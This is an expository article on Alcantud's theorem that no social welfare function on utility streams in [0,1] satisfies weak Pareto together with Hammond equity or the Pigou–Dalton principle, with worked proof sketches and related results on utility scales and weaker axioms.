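# Alcantud's theorem on inequality aversion and weak Pareto for infinite utility streams

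## The axioms and what the theorem says

Alcantud's theorem is an impossibility result in welfare economics about comparing futures that have no last generation. Suppose a planner wants to give every such future a real number as its score, with better futures scoring higher. The score should rise whenever every generation gains, and it should also satisfy some standard principle in favour of narrowing the gap between a rich generation and a poor one. The theorem is that no score does both when a generation's welfare can take any value from 0 to 1. José Carlos R. Alcantud proved this in *Inequality averse criteria for evaluating infinite utility streams* (2010), which the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2012.

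The problem belongs to the study of intergenerational equity, which asks how much the welfare of later people should count compared with the welfare of people alive now. Applied economists usually discount, which means they multiply each generation's welfare by a factor that shrinks with time and then add up the results. Frank Ramsey objected in 1928 that discounting is "ethically indefensible", and Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams*, treat his remark as an origin of the modern debate. Without discounting, though, the sum over an endless future is often infinite and so useless for comparison. Many theorists therefore write down conditions, or axioms, that a good ranking of futures ought to meet, and try to prove either that some ranking meets them all or that none can.

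### Orderings and social welfare functions

A utility stream is an infinite sequence of numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃, …), where xₙ is the welfare of generation n. The utility scale Y is the set of welfare levels that a generation can have. In Alcantud's theorem, Y is the interval [0,1], which contains all real numbers from 0 to 1.

An ordering of streams is a ranking that is complete (of any two streams, at least one is as good as the other) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). A social welfare function W assigns a real number to each stream. Every social welfare function produces an ordering in which x is at least as good as y exactly when W(x) is at least W(y). Economists call an ordering representable if some social welfare function produces it.

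Not every ordering is representable. A standard example is the lexicographic ordering of pairs of real numbers: the pair with the larger first entry is better, and the second entry matters only to break ties. Suppose some function W represented it. For every real number a, the pair (a, 1) is better than (a, 0), so there is a gap on the number line between W(a, 0) and W(a, 1). If b is larger than a, then (b, 0) is better than (a, 1), so the gap for b lies entirely above the gap for a. W would thus need a separate gap for each real number. Each gap contains a fraction, and separate gaps contain different fractions. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so W cannot exist, even though the ordering is easy to apply to any two pairs. Alcantud's proof also relies on the fact that the number line cannot hold a separate gap for every real number.

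### Axioms of efficiency and equal treatment

In the examples below, the last level shown repeats forever. Weak Pareto requires a stream to be strictly better than another if every generation is strictly better off, so it ranks (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, …) above (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …). It does not rank (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) against (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), because only generation 1 gains. Strong Pareto ranks the first of these above the second, since it requires a stream to be strictly better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. Monotonicity requires only that a stream be no worse if no generation is worse off, so (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, …) must score at least as high as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …) but may tie with it.

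Strong Pareto implies both weak Pareto and monotonicity, neither of which implies the other. Alcantud considers strong Pareto excessive for some purposes when the population is infinite, but says the spirit of weak Pareto "rarely raises objections".

Anonymity, the axiom of equal treatment, requires that swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations leave a stream equally good. For example, (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, …) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, …) must be ranked equally. This rules out favoring people merely because they live earlier. Anonymity does not by itself restrict how inequality is treated, since a swap doesn't change the overall distribution of welfare.

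### Hammond equity and the Pigou–Dalton principle

The axioms of inequality aversion apply to pairs of streams that differ for only two generations. In the old stream, the poorer generation has level a and the richer one has level d. In the new stream, their levels are b and c respectively, with a < b < c < d. The poorer generation has gained and the richer one has lost, but the poorer one is still poorer.

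Hammond equity, which Peter Hammond introduced in 1976, applies when a better-off generation loses, a worse-off generation gains, the first remains better off than the second, and all other generations are unaffected. It requires the new stream to be at least as good as the old one. For example, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) must be at least as good as (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, …), although generation 1 loses 0.6 and generation 2 gains only 0.1. The same requirement would apply if the loss were a thousand times the gain.

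That makes the axiom contentious even among egalitarians. Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, compare the four-person distributions (11, 11, 1000, 1000) and (10, 100, 1000, 1000). The first is at least as good by Hammond equity, because the poorest person gains 1 while the next poorest loses 89. Yet the first is more unequal by the Gini measure and several other common measures of inequality. They also report Hammond's defence that the axiom is demanding only if differences in utility are comparable between people. If only levels are comparable, it is meaningless to call the loss large and the gain small.

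The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle does rely on utility differences. Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton formulated the idea for incomes in the early twentieth century, and the version for streams applies it to utility. Under this principle, moving a fixed amount of utility from a richer to a poorer generation, without reversing their ranks, makes the stream strictly better. In the notation above, the gain b − a must equal the loss d − c. For example, a transfer of 0.2 turns (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, …) into (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, …), which is strictly better. The principle does not apply to the Hammond example, where the poor generation gains less than half of what the rich one loses.

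Alcantud, like Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2005) in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, lets a transfer end in exact equality (b = c), whereas Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, require the poor generation to remain strictly poorer.

So Hammond equity applies to far more pairs of streams than Pigou–Dalton, but it requires only that one stream be "not worse" than the other, where Pigou–Dalton requires it to be "strictly better". Dubey and Laguzzi observed in 2020 that a ranking on which all streams are equally good trivially satisfies Hammond equity and anonymity. Such a ranking violates Pigou–Dalton. Hammond equity therefore has no practical force until one adds a condition, such as a Pareto axiom, that makes some streams strictly better than others. Replacing "not worse" with "strictly better"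 in Hammond equity gives a separate axiom, strong equity.

### The three propositions

Before Alcantud's paper, economists already knew that strong Pareto causes trouble. On the scale [0,1], no social welfare function satisfies strong Pareto together with either Hammond equity or Pigou–Dalton, a fact that Alcantud derives from an earlier theorem by Banerjee. The open question was whether a milder efficiency requirement, weak Pareto plus monotonicity, would leave room for a function. It does not. For streams with levels in [0,1], Alcantud proved:

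- Proposition 1: no social welfare function satisfies both weak Pareto and the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle.
- Proposition 2: no social welfare function satisfies both weak Pareto and Hammond equity.
- Proposition 3: no social welfare function satisfies both weak Pareto and very weak inequality aversion.

Very weak inequality aversion is Alcantud's variant of Hammond equity for changes that leave two generations equally well off. If a poorer generation at utility a and a richer one at d both move to a common level strictly between a and d, and the other generations stay the same, the new stream must be at least as good as the old one. For example, (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, …) must be at least as good as (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, …).

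For monotonic functions, very weak inequality aversion is equivalent to Hammond equity. For example, Hammond equity requires (0.3, 0.2, …) to be at least as good as (0.9, 0.1, …). Very weak inequality aversion implies that (0.2, 0.2, …) is at least as good as (0.9, 0.1, …), and monotonicity implies that (0.3, 0.2, …) is at least as good as (0.2, 0.2, …). A similar argument proves the converse. Without monotonicity the two axioms need not be equivalent, so Proposition 3 needs its own proof. Proposition 2 does not follow from Proposition 1 either, because Bossert and colleagues show that Hammond equity implies Pigou–Dalton in the presence of strong Pareto, but Alcantud assumes only weak Pareto.

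None of the propositions assumes anonymity or continuity (the condition that small changes in a stream never cause jumps in its ranking), and Alcantud stresses that the proofs don't use monotonicity either. An impossibility theorem is stronger the less it assumes, and earlier ones in this field often relied on anonymity or continuity. Here, a planner cannot avoid the impossibility by favouring earlier generations or accepting a score that jumps.

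The propositions show that an ordering of infinite utility streams on [0,1] that satisfies weak Pareto and one of the three equity axioms cannot be represented by a social welfare function. They do not rule out orderings that are both efficient and averse to inequality. Such orderings exist, as Bossert and colleagues proved and Alcantud's introduction points out.

A function can satisfy either weak Pareto or an inequality-aversion axiom on its own. The rule W(x) = x₁, which depends only on generation 1's utility, satisfies weak Pareto. For Hammond equity, Dubey and Laguzzi give the example of the limit inferior, which is roughly the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning in the long run. Functions that satisfy Pigou–Dalton on [0,1] also exist, but the proofs Dubey and Laguzzi cite use the axiom of choice and give no formula.

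### Finitely many generations

With finitely many generations, weak Pareto and Hammond equity are compatible, because ranking distributions by their minimum, the level of the worst-off generation, satisfies both. If every generation gains, the one that is now worst off is above its own old level, which was no lower than the old minimum, so the minimum has risen and weak Pareto holds. In the changes Hammond equity covers, the generation that loses still ends up above the one that gains, and the one that gains ends up above where it started, so the minimum cannot fall and Hammond equity holds. Bosmans and Ooghe prove that ranking by the minimum is the only way to satisfy weak Pareto, Hammond equity, anonymity and continuity.

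This result depends on weak rather than strong Pareto. Under strong Pareto and anonymity, Hammond equity leads to the leximin ordering, which compares the lowest levels, then the second lowest if those tie, and so on. Alcantud (2012) notes in the conference slides *Ordering infinite utility streams* that leximin is not representable even for two people.

The minimum does not satisfy Pigou–Dalton, since a transfer between two generations that are both well above the bottom does not change it. The sum of the square roots of the utilities does satisfy it. For example, if two generations have utilities 0.64 and 0.01, the sum is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. A transfer of 0.15 from the first to the second brings them to 0.49 and 0.16, and the sum rises to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, used this function to model a compromise between efficiency and justice.

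This is because the square root is strictly concave, so an extra unit of utility adds more to the score when the starting level is lower. Any other strictly increasing and strictly concave function would also work. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, and Adler and Norheim list Pigou–Dalton among its properties in a chapter of *Prioritarianism in Practice*. The score also satisfies weak Pareto, because every term of the sum grows when everyone gains.

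However, the sum of square roots violates Hammond equity. Moving from (0.81, 0.01) to (0.09, 0.04) lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5, but under Hammond equity this move must not lower the score.

### The same functions on endless streams

An endless stream need not have a lowest level, so the minimum must be replaced by the infimum, the largest number that no level in the stream falls below. Every generation has exactly twice as much in (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) as in (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, …). But both streams fall towards 0 without reaching it, so both have infimum 0 and receive the same score, which violates weak Pareto. The gains from moving to the first stream shrink over time. Generation 1 gains 1/2, generation 100 gains 1/200, and for any positive amount, some generation gains less. The infimum still satisfies Hammond equity, by the same reasoning as for the minimum.

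The plain sum of square roots is infinite both when everyone has 0.25 and when everyone has 0.36, so it ranks the two streams equally even though everyone is better off in the second. Discounting fixes this. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the score of a stream is √x₁ + β√x₂ + β²√x₃ + …. This total is finite when all utilities lie in [0,1], and it satisfies strong Pareto and therefore weak Pareto.

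But discounting favours earlier generations, and Adler and Treich (2015) point out in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that it is inconsistent with anonymity. In an example from Alcantud's slides, with β = 0.95, a world in which the first 14 generations have welfare 1 and all later ones have 0 scores higher than a world in which the first 14 have 0 and all later ones have 1. Taking square roots does not change this ranking, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots.

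The same bias makes the score violate Pigou–Dalton. If the rich generation at 0.64 is generation 1 and the poor one at 0.01 is generation t, the same transfer of 0.15 lowers the rich generation's term by 0.1. The poor generation's square root rises by 0.3, but the score multiplies that increase by β^(t−1). The transfer therefore lowers the total when β^(t−1) is below one third, although Pigou–Dalton requires the total to rise. With β = 0.95, this happens from generation 23 onwards.

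Replacing the square root with another concave function would not prevent the failure. On [0,1] the poor generation gains some fixed amount, which discounting shrinks towards zero as t grows, while generation 1's loss stays the same. A β closer to 1 only delays the failure, which begins at generation 111 when β = 0.99.

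## How the proof works, beginning with Basu and Mitra's

The infimum and the discounted sum fail for different reasons, so their failures don't show that every function must fail. Alcantud proves this with the kind of counting argument that shows no score can represent the lexicographic ordering of pairs. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra had used the same kind of argument in 2003 to prove that no function satisfies both strong Pareto and anonymity. Their theorem strengthened a 1960s result by dropping its assumption of continuity.

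### Diamond's theorem

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from a short list of axioms. Peter Diamond then asked whether such impatience is unavoidable, and in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) he explored what several sets of axioms imply about it. The paper's best-known result is that no ordering of streams on [0,1] satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity together. According to Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, Diamond credited this result to Menahem Yaari.

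The continuity requirement depends on how we measure the distance between streams. Diamond used two measures. Under the one that gives later generations less and less weight, the conflict between continuity, anonymity and strong Pareto has a short proof. Consider the streams in which one generation has welfare 1 and all others have 0. By anonymity, all of them are as good as (1, 0, 0, …). As the generation with welfare 1 moves further into the future, the stream approaches (0, 0, 0, …). Continuity then implies that (0, 0, 0, …) is at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …), which contradicts strong Pareto.

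This is not very surprising, since a distance that gives little weight to the far future has impatience built in. Diamond's other measure is the largest gap between two streams in any one generation, which weights all generations equally. Under this measure, the streams with a single 1 are all at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, …), so the short argument fails, but the theorem still holds.

One can still attribute the conflict to the choice of distance. In his 2012 slides, Alcantud reports that Lars-Gunnar Svensson found a different distance measure, based on the sum of the gaps across all generations, under which strong Pareto, anonymity and continuity are compatible. He also quotes Svensson's remark that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement".

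### Basu and Mitra's proof

Basu and Mitra avoided this dispute in *Aggregating infinite utility streams with intergenerational equity* (2003) by dropping continuity. They required only that the ranking come from a social welfare function, which need not be continuous. This requirement is weaker than Diamond's because, as Lauwers notes, every ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and is continuous in the largest-gap sense can be represented by such a function. The function scores each stream by the constant stream that is exactly as good, so a stream as good as (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …) scores 0.4. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore implies Diamond's. It also holds even with only two welfare levels, 0 and 1.

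The proof starts with the assumption that some function W on these two-level streams satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. The generations are matched, in order, with a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, such as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, ..., so that each generation has its own fraction. For every real number z between 0 and 1, let a(z) be the stream in which a generation gets 1 if its fraction is below z and 0 otherwise. Let b(z) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to 1. By strong Pareto, W(b(z)) is higher than W(a(z)), so there is an open interval between these two values.

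Now take a larger number t. Basu and Mitra show that W(a(t)) is higher than W(b(z)), which puts the whole interval for t above the whole interval for z. For z = 0.3 and t = 0.45, the streams begin as follows:

- a(0.3) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- b(0.3) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- a(0.45) = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, …)

Strong Pareto does not yet rank b(0.3) against a(0.45), because generation 1 is better off in b(0.3). But anonymity lets us swap generations 1 and 2 in b(0.3), which gives (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) with the same score. No generation is now better off than in a(0.45), and generation 7 is worse off, so a(0.45) scores higher. At most one swap is needed for any z and t, because infinitely many fractions lie between them, so some generation can always take the extra 1 and infinitely many others remain to make the comparison strict.

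Thus W would assign each real number between 0 and 1 an open interval of scores, and no two of these intervals would overlap. As with the lexicographic ordering, each interval would contain a fraction that is in none of the others. Fractions can be put in a list, so the real numbers between 0 and 1 could be too, which Georg Cantor proved impossible.

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, give a variant that some readers may find easier to picture. As a function of z, W(a(z)) is increasing, and it has to jump at every z because all later values lie above W(b(z)). But an increasing function can jump only at points that can be put in a list.

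Crespo and colleagues' variant also avoids an objection to strong Pareto, that a single generation among infinitely many should perhaps not affect the score. Instead of one extra 1, they add infinitely many, for generations whose fractions form a sequence falling towards z. For any t above z, all but finitely many of those fractions are below t, and infinitely many other fractions lie between z and t. So a(t) is still better than the stream with the added 1s for infinitely many generations and worse for at most finitely many. The clash with anonymity therefore remains even if the score has to rise only when infinitely many generations gain and none loses.

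In 2007 Basu and Mitra replaced strong Pareto with weak Pareto and proved that on [0,1] it too is incompatible with anonymity. Their proof needed more than two welfare levels, because with only 0 and 1 the one change that benefits every generation is from (0, 0, 0, …) to (1, 1, 1, …), and weak Pareto ranks only that pair of streams.

### Replacing anonymity with inequality aversion

After these results, a planner who wanted a numerical score could still give up anonymity and favour some dates over others, while insisting that narrowing the gap between two generations is no loss, or is a gain. Alcantud showed that no such score can satisfy weak Pareto when utilities range over [0,1].

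Alcantud's proof uses the equity axiom where Basu and Mitra's uses swaps. A swap leaves the score unchanged, whereas Hammond equity implies only that narrowing a gap never lowers the score, so widening a gap never raises it. This is enough because, to keep the intervals apart, Alcantud only has to show that one stream scores higher than another. He can start from the stream that should score higher and widen gaps in it, which never raises its score. If the resulting stream still scores higher than the other one, so does the original.

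Basu and Mitra encoded each real number as a pattern of 0s and 1s across generations, whereas Alcantud uses it directly as a welfare level.

### The proof for Hammond equity

Suppose that W satisfies weak Pareto and Hammond equity on [0,1]. For each real number x between 0 and 1/2, define two streams:

- the lower stream for x is (x + 0.01, x + 0.001, x + 0.0001, …), with score L(x)
- the upper stream for x is (x + 0.1, x + 0.01, x + 0.001, …), with score R(x)

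Every generation is better off in the upper stream, so weak Pareto makes R(x) greater than L(x), which leaves an interval between them. The advantage shrinks from 0.09 for generation 1 to 0.009 for generation 2 and so on, and both streams fall towards x.

It remains to show that L(y) is above R(x) whenever y is greater than x. If y exceeds x by more than 0.09, weak Pareto is enough. For example, with x = 0.30 and y = 0.40, the lower stream for y is (0.41, 0.401, 0.4001, …), which gives every generation more than the upper stream for x, (0.40, 0.31, 0.301, …).

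When the two numbers are closer, some early generations are better off in the upper stream for x. With x = 0.30 and y = 0.35, this is true only of generation 1:

| Stream | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower stream for 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.351 | 0.3501 | 0.35001 |
| The same stream after widening one gap | 0.50 | 0.3305 | 0.3501 | 0.35001 |
| Upper stream for 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.301 | 0.3001 |

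Generation 2 has 0.351 in the lower stream for 0.35 and needs only a little more than 0.31 to do better than in the upper stream for 0.30. Alcantud lowers it to 0.3305, halfway between those values, and raises generation 1 from 0.36 to 0.50. Generation 1 was already richer, so this widens the gap. By Hammond equity, (0.36, 0.351, 0.3501, …) is at least as good as (0.50, 0.3305, 0.3501, …). The widened stream gives every generation more than the upper stream for 0.30, so weak Pareto ranks it strictly higher. Hence L(0.35) is above R(0.30).

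In this step generation 1 gains 0.14 and generation 2 loses 0.0205. Hammond equity does not depend on the sizes of the gain and loss, so a large gain for an earlier generation can require only a small loss for a later one.

If y is even closer to x, more generations start out behind. For x = 0.30 and y = 0.305, the lower stream for y is (0.315, 0.306, 0.3051, 0.30501, …), which is behind (0.40, 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001, …) for generations 1 and 2. Alcantud's recipe then takes two steps, first raising generation 1 to 0.50 while lowering generation 3 to 0.30305, then raising generation 2 to 0.40 while lowering generation 4 to 0.302555. The resulting stream is ahead for every generation.

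The number of steps is always finite. The lower stream for y never falls below y, while the upper stream for x falls towards x, so it eventually drops below y and stays there. Only the generations before that point can be behind. Each needs one step, with a later generation as its partner, and there are always enough later generations. If generation m is the first one ahead, m − 1 steps are enough, which is five steps even when y exceeds x by only a millionth.

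The proof would not work with infinitely many steps. Transitivity links the two ends of a finite chain of comparisons, but an endless chain has no last stream to compare with the upper stream for x. A continuity axiom might make that comparison possible, but Alcantud doesn't assume one.

Because L(y) is greater than R(x) for every such pair, the intervals are disjoint. As before, the real line cannot contain that many disjoint intervals, so W cannot exist. Alcantud proves Proposition 3, on very weak inequality aversion, using the same upper streams but the constant stream (x, x, x, …) as the lower one.

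### The proof for Pigou–Dalton

Pigou–Dalton applies only when one generation's gain equals another's loss, so a late generation that can give up only a little utility cannot offset a large gain to an early one. Alcantud therefore takes the same small amount from each of many late generations.

For this proof, L(x) is the score of (1 − x, x, x, x, …) and R(x) is the score of (1 − x/2, x + e, x + e², x + e³, …), where e is positive and small enough that x + e is below 1/2. By weak Pareto, R(x) is again greater than L(x).

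Take x = 0.30, y = 0.35 and e = 0.1. The task is to show that (0.65, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, …) scores higher than (0.85, 0.40, 0.31, 0.301, …). The first stream is behind by 0.20 for generation 1 and by 0.05 for generation 2, but it is ahead by at least 0.04 for every later generation. So each of those later generations can give up 0.03 and still be ahead.

Seven of them, generations 3 to 9, each give 0.03 to generation 1, which rises to 0.86. Generations 10 and 11 each give 0.03 to generation 2, which rises to 0.41. Each of these nine transfers takes from a generation that is no richer than the recipient, so it is a Pigou–Dalton transfer in reverse and lowers the score. (Generations 2 and 10 both start at 0.35, so the reverse of their transfer ends in equality, which Alcantud's version of the principle allows.) The final stream has 0.86, 0.41, nine generations at 0.32, then 0.35 forever. It is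 better for every generation than (0.85, 0.40, 0.31, 0.301, …), so by weak Pareto it has a higher score than that stream, and therefore so does the stream before the transfers.

In general, generation 1 receives k₁ transfers and generations 2 to n₀ receive k₂ each, where n₀ is the last generation that is not yet ahead. The total is k₁ + k₂(n₀ − 1), or 7 + 2 × 1 = 9 here. This total grows quickly as y approaches x, because each donor has less to spare. With y = 0.301 and transfers of 0.0008, it takes 561 transfers, while the Hammond proof takes two steps for the same pair. But the early generations need only a fixed total, and the tail has infinitely many donors.

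Alcantud notes that the proof needs only a weaker version of Pigou–Dalton, in which transfers from rich to poor never make a stream worse. This is enough because the final comparison by weak Pareto is already strict.

### What each assumption contributes

Functions that satisfy only one of the two axioms show how the Hammond proof depends on both. The rule W(x) = x₁ satisfies weak Pareto but not Hammond equity. It gives the two streams for 0.30 scores of 0.31 and 0.40, and the two for 0.35 scores of 0.36 and 0.45. Each number still has its interval, but the intervals overlap, so the same fraction can lie in many of them.

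The limit inferior, Dubey and Laguzzi's example, satisfies Hammond equity but not weak Pareto. Both streams for 0.30 fall towards 0.30, so both have a limit inferior of 0.30, and there is no interval between their values.

The infinite horizon guarantees that the lower stream for y eventually gets ahead of the upper stream for x, however close y is to x. Suppose there were only two generations, with x = 0.30 and y = 0.301. The lower pair for y would be (0.311, 0.302) and the upper pair for x would be (0.40, 0.31). Both generations are better off in the upper pair for x, so weak Pareto would put R(x) above L(y), and the intervals would overlap. The same happens with any fixed number of generations once y is close enough to x. This is how the minimum can satisfy both axioms for a finite population.

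The proof uses the real numbers in two places. The utility scale [0,1] gives a pair of streams for every real number between 0 and 1/2, which is more pairs than even an infinite list can hold. The scores are also real numbers, so the interval between any two different scores contains a fraction.

An ordering that satisfies the same axioms but assigns no scores meets only the first of these conditions. It ranks the lower stream for x below the upper stream for x, and the upper stream for x below the lower stream for any larger y. All of Alcantud's comparisons between streams hold for such an ordering, and they lead to a contradiction only when the streams must also have real-number scores.

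## Which utility scales and weaker axioms remove the clash

Alcantud's proof for Hammond equity uses streams that fall forever towards a limit. Such streams cannot exist if the utility scale is well-ordered, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence of levels. Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra showed in 2015 that a social welfare function can satisfy both weak Pareto and Hammond equity if and only if the scale is well-ordered.

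### Well-ordered scales

A well-ordered utility scale has no infinite descending sequence of levels, so every stream has a lowest level that some generation occupies. Ranking streams by this minimum therefore satisfies weak Pareto and Hammond equity, for the same reasons as with a finite population.

The scale 1, 2, 3, … is well-ordered. So is the scale of fractions n/(n+1), or 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, even though its levels crowd together just below 1. The negative integers and the scale 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are not well-ordered, because both descend forever. The two scales of fractions are almost mirror images, since n/(n+1) equals 1 − 1/(n+1). They have equally many levels with the same spacing, but only the first allows a function.

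On the negative integers the minimum fails because a stream like (−1, −2, −3, …) has none. Alcantud's method shows that every other function fails too. For each real number r from 2 to 3, let the upper stream give generation n the level −rn, rounded up to a whole number, and let the lower stream give everyone one level less. Weak Pareto then puts an interval between their scores. Now compare two of these streams:

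- the lower stream for 2 is (−3, −5, −7, −9, …)
- the upper stream for 3 is (−3, −6, −9, −12, …)

The first stream falls more slowly, so it is ahead for every generation except generation 1, where the two tie. Raising generation 1 to −2 and lowering generation 3 from −7 to −8 widens a gap, so by Hammond equity it cannot raise the score. The result, (−2, −5, −8, −9, …), is better for everyone than the upper stream for r = 3. For any two values of r, the slower-falling stream's lead eventually exceeds any given number of levels, so finitely many such steps are enough. Each real number therefore again needs its own interval of scores.

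Both axioms depend only on the order of the utility levels, so the impossibility holds on the scale 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and on every other scale that contains an infinite strictly decreasing sequence, including [0,1].

In *Evaluations of Infinite Utility Streams*, Alcantud and García-Sanz defend scales with separate steps as realistic because human perception "is not endlessly fine" and money has a smallest unit. Rounding every welfare level in [0,1] to six decimal places would be enough to give every stream a lowest level, so that streams could be ranked by their minimum. But a smallest unit does not make a scale well-ordered if welfare has no floor, as the negative integers show.

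### Anonymity fails on fewer scales

Anonymity is easier to combine with weak Pareto than Hammond equity is. Dubey and Mitra proved in 2011 that some function satisfies both anonymity and weak Pareto exactly when the utility scale contains no set of levels ordered like the integers, in steps that continue forever upwards and downwards.

The negative integers contain no such copy, and the maximum is a suitable function there. Every stream of negative integers has a highest level, and swapping generations does not change it. If everyone gains, the generation that was best off rises above the old maximum. However, the maximum violates Hammond equity because it falls when the single best-off generation gives something up. A planner using the negative integers can treat all dates alike and reward universal gains, but cannot both reward universal gains and satisfy Hammond equity.

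The scales 1/n and n/(n+1) each allow a function too, but their union does not, because it contains …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which is an ordered copy of the integers. Any scale without such a copy splits into a well-ordered lower part and an upper part with no infinite ascending sequence. A function can then score a stream by its minimum if some generation's utility is in the lower part, and by its maximum otherwise.

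Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) found in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that strengthening the efficiency axiom to almost weak Pareto does not shrink this set of scales. Almost weak Pareto requires the score to rise whenever no generation loses and all but finitely many gain.

The minimum violates this axiom, since (1, 2, 2, …) and (1, 3, 3, …) both have minimum 1. On the scale 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi instead prefer the stream with fewer generations at level 1. If the counts tie, they compare the counts at level 2, and so on, stopping at the first level that infinitely many generations occupy. This ranks (1, 3, 3, …) higher, because the streams tie at level 1 and it has no generations at level 2, while the other stream has infinitely many.

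Many lexicographic comparisons are not representable, but this one is, because a list of benchmark profiles is enough to separate any two unequal streams. A stream's score increases by 1/2 if the stream is at least as good as the first benchmark, by 1/4 if it is at least as good as the second, and so on. The score also satisfies Hammond equity, because narrowing a gap removes one generation from the lowest of the levels involved, which cannot make the counts worse.

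### Weaker and stronger Pareto axioms

A planner who wants to keep the scale [0,1] can replace weak Pareto with a weaker axiom. Weak Pareto requires the score to rise whenever everyone gains, even if the gains shrink towards zero along the stream. The weaker axiom requires a rise only when everyone gains at least some fixed amount, such as 0.001. Dubey and Laguzzi note that the limit inferior satisfies both this axiom and Hammond equity. A gain of at least 0.001 for everyone raises the limit inferior by at least 0.001, and changing the utilities of two generations does not affect it.

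The limit inferior doesn't depend on any finite number of generations, though. A million generations at 0 followed by 0.5 forever scores the same as 0.5 from the start. The infimum satisfies the same two axioms but gives the first stream a score of 0. Both functions need a utility scale with a lower bound. On the negative integers, every gain is at least 1, so the weaker axiom is equivalent to weak Pareto and no function satisfies both axioms.

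Alcantud and García-Sanz prove that strong Pareto conflicts with Hammond equity on every scale with at least four levels. With three or fewer, Hammond equity never applies. On the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, each real number can be given a lower and an upper stream. One special generation gets 2 in the lower stream and 3 in the upper one, and in both streams the other generations get a pattern of 0s and 1s that encodes the number, as in Basu and Mitra's proof. By Hammond equity, lowering the special generation from 3 to 2 while raising another from 0 to 1 cannot reduce the score. A larger real number also turns further 0s into 1s, so by strong Pareto its lower stream scores strictly higher than the smaller number's upper stream.

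Another efficiency axiom, weak dominance, requires the score to rise when one generation gains and the others stay the same. It is incompatible with Hammond equity when utilities can take any value in [0,1], which Alcantud and García-Sanz prove by varying the levels of only two generations. But they also construct a function that satisfies weak dominance, weak Pareto, anonymity and even strong equity when utilities are limited to 0, 1, 2, ….

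They value each step up the scale at half the step before it, so that one step up for a poorer generation outweighs any loss by a richer one that still ends up at least as well off as the poorer one. The sum of these values over a stream is infinite, so they group streams into families in which any two members agree from some generation onwards, choose a reference stream in each family, and add up the differences from it. They then compress this total into a range of length 1 and add the lowest utility in the stream, which rises by at least 1 when everyone gains.

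The function is not monotonic. The reference streams of different families are unrelated, so a stream can score lower than another even though no generation is worse off in it. No other choice of reference streams would fix this, because weak dominance and monotonicity together imply strong Pareto. When several generations gain, raising one generation's utility first must increase the score, and then raising the others' cannot reduce it. The authors say the result has "limited theoretical interest" for this reason.

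### Hammond equity for the future

One can also weaken the equity axiom. Hammond equity for the future, which Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden introduced in 2004, covers only sacrifices that generation 1 makes for everyone after it. Suppose all later generations have the same utility level, and generation 1 gives something up but stays better off than they are. If all later generations gain, the new stream must be at least as good as the old one. So (0.5, 0.11, 0.11, …) must be at least as good as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, …). A utilitarian can accept this ranking too, since infinitely many people gain 0.01 each. Discounted utilitarianism violates the axiom. With β = 0.95, the later gains add up to 0.19, less than generation 1's loss of 0.4.

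Alcantud notes that on [0,1] it is trivial to satisfy this axiom together with monotonicity and weak Pareto. The rule W(x) = x₂ does so, but it makes generation 2 a dictator. Anonymity would exclude such rules, but it is incompatible with weak Pareto on this scale. He therefore tries a different condition, independent future. If two streams give generation 1 the same utility, deleting generation 1 and moving every later generation forward one place must not change their ranking. W(x) = x₂ violates this condition because, after the deletion, it compares the utilities of the original generation 3.

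Alcantud proves in Proposition 4 that no function on streams of utilities in [0,1] satisfies independent future, Hammond equity for the future and weak Pareto. Together the three axioms rank 0.5 forever above (1, 0.497, 0.497, …). Independent future lets us repeat the step from generation 2 onwards, so (1, 0.497, 0.497, …) ranks above (1, 1, 0.494, 0.494, …), and so on. With small enough steps, 0.5 forever ranks above a million generations at 1 followed by 0.49 forever. The impossibility proof relies for its disjoint intervals on this extreme kind of ranking, in which a constant stream at y ranks above any stream that falls towards a lower number x, however well off the first generations are.

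### Strict inequality aversion

A constant score satisfies Hammond equity but not Pigou–Dalton, though some other functions on [0,1] do satisfy Pigou–Dalton. Sakamoto (2012) proved in *Impossibilities of Paretian Social Welfare Functions for Infinite Utility Streams* that Pigou–Dalton is compatible with weak dominance, but that none of the distributive equity axioms he considered is compatible with weak Pareto.

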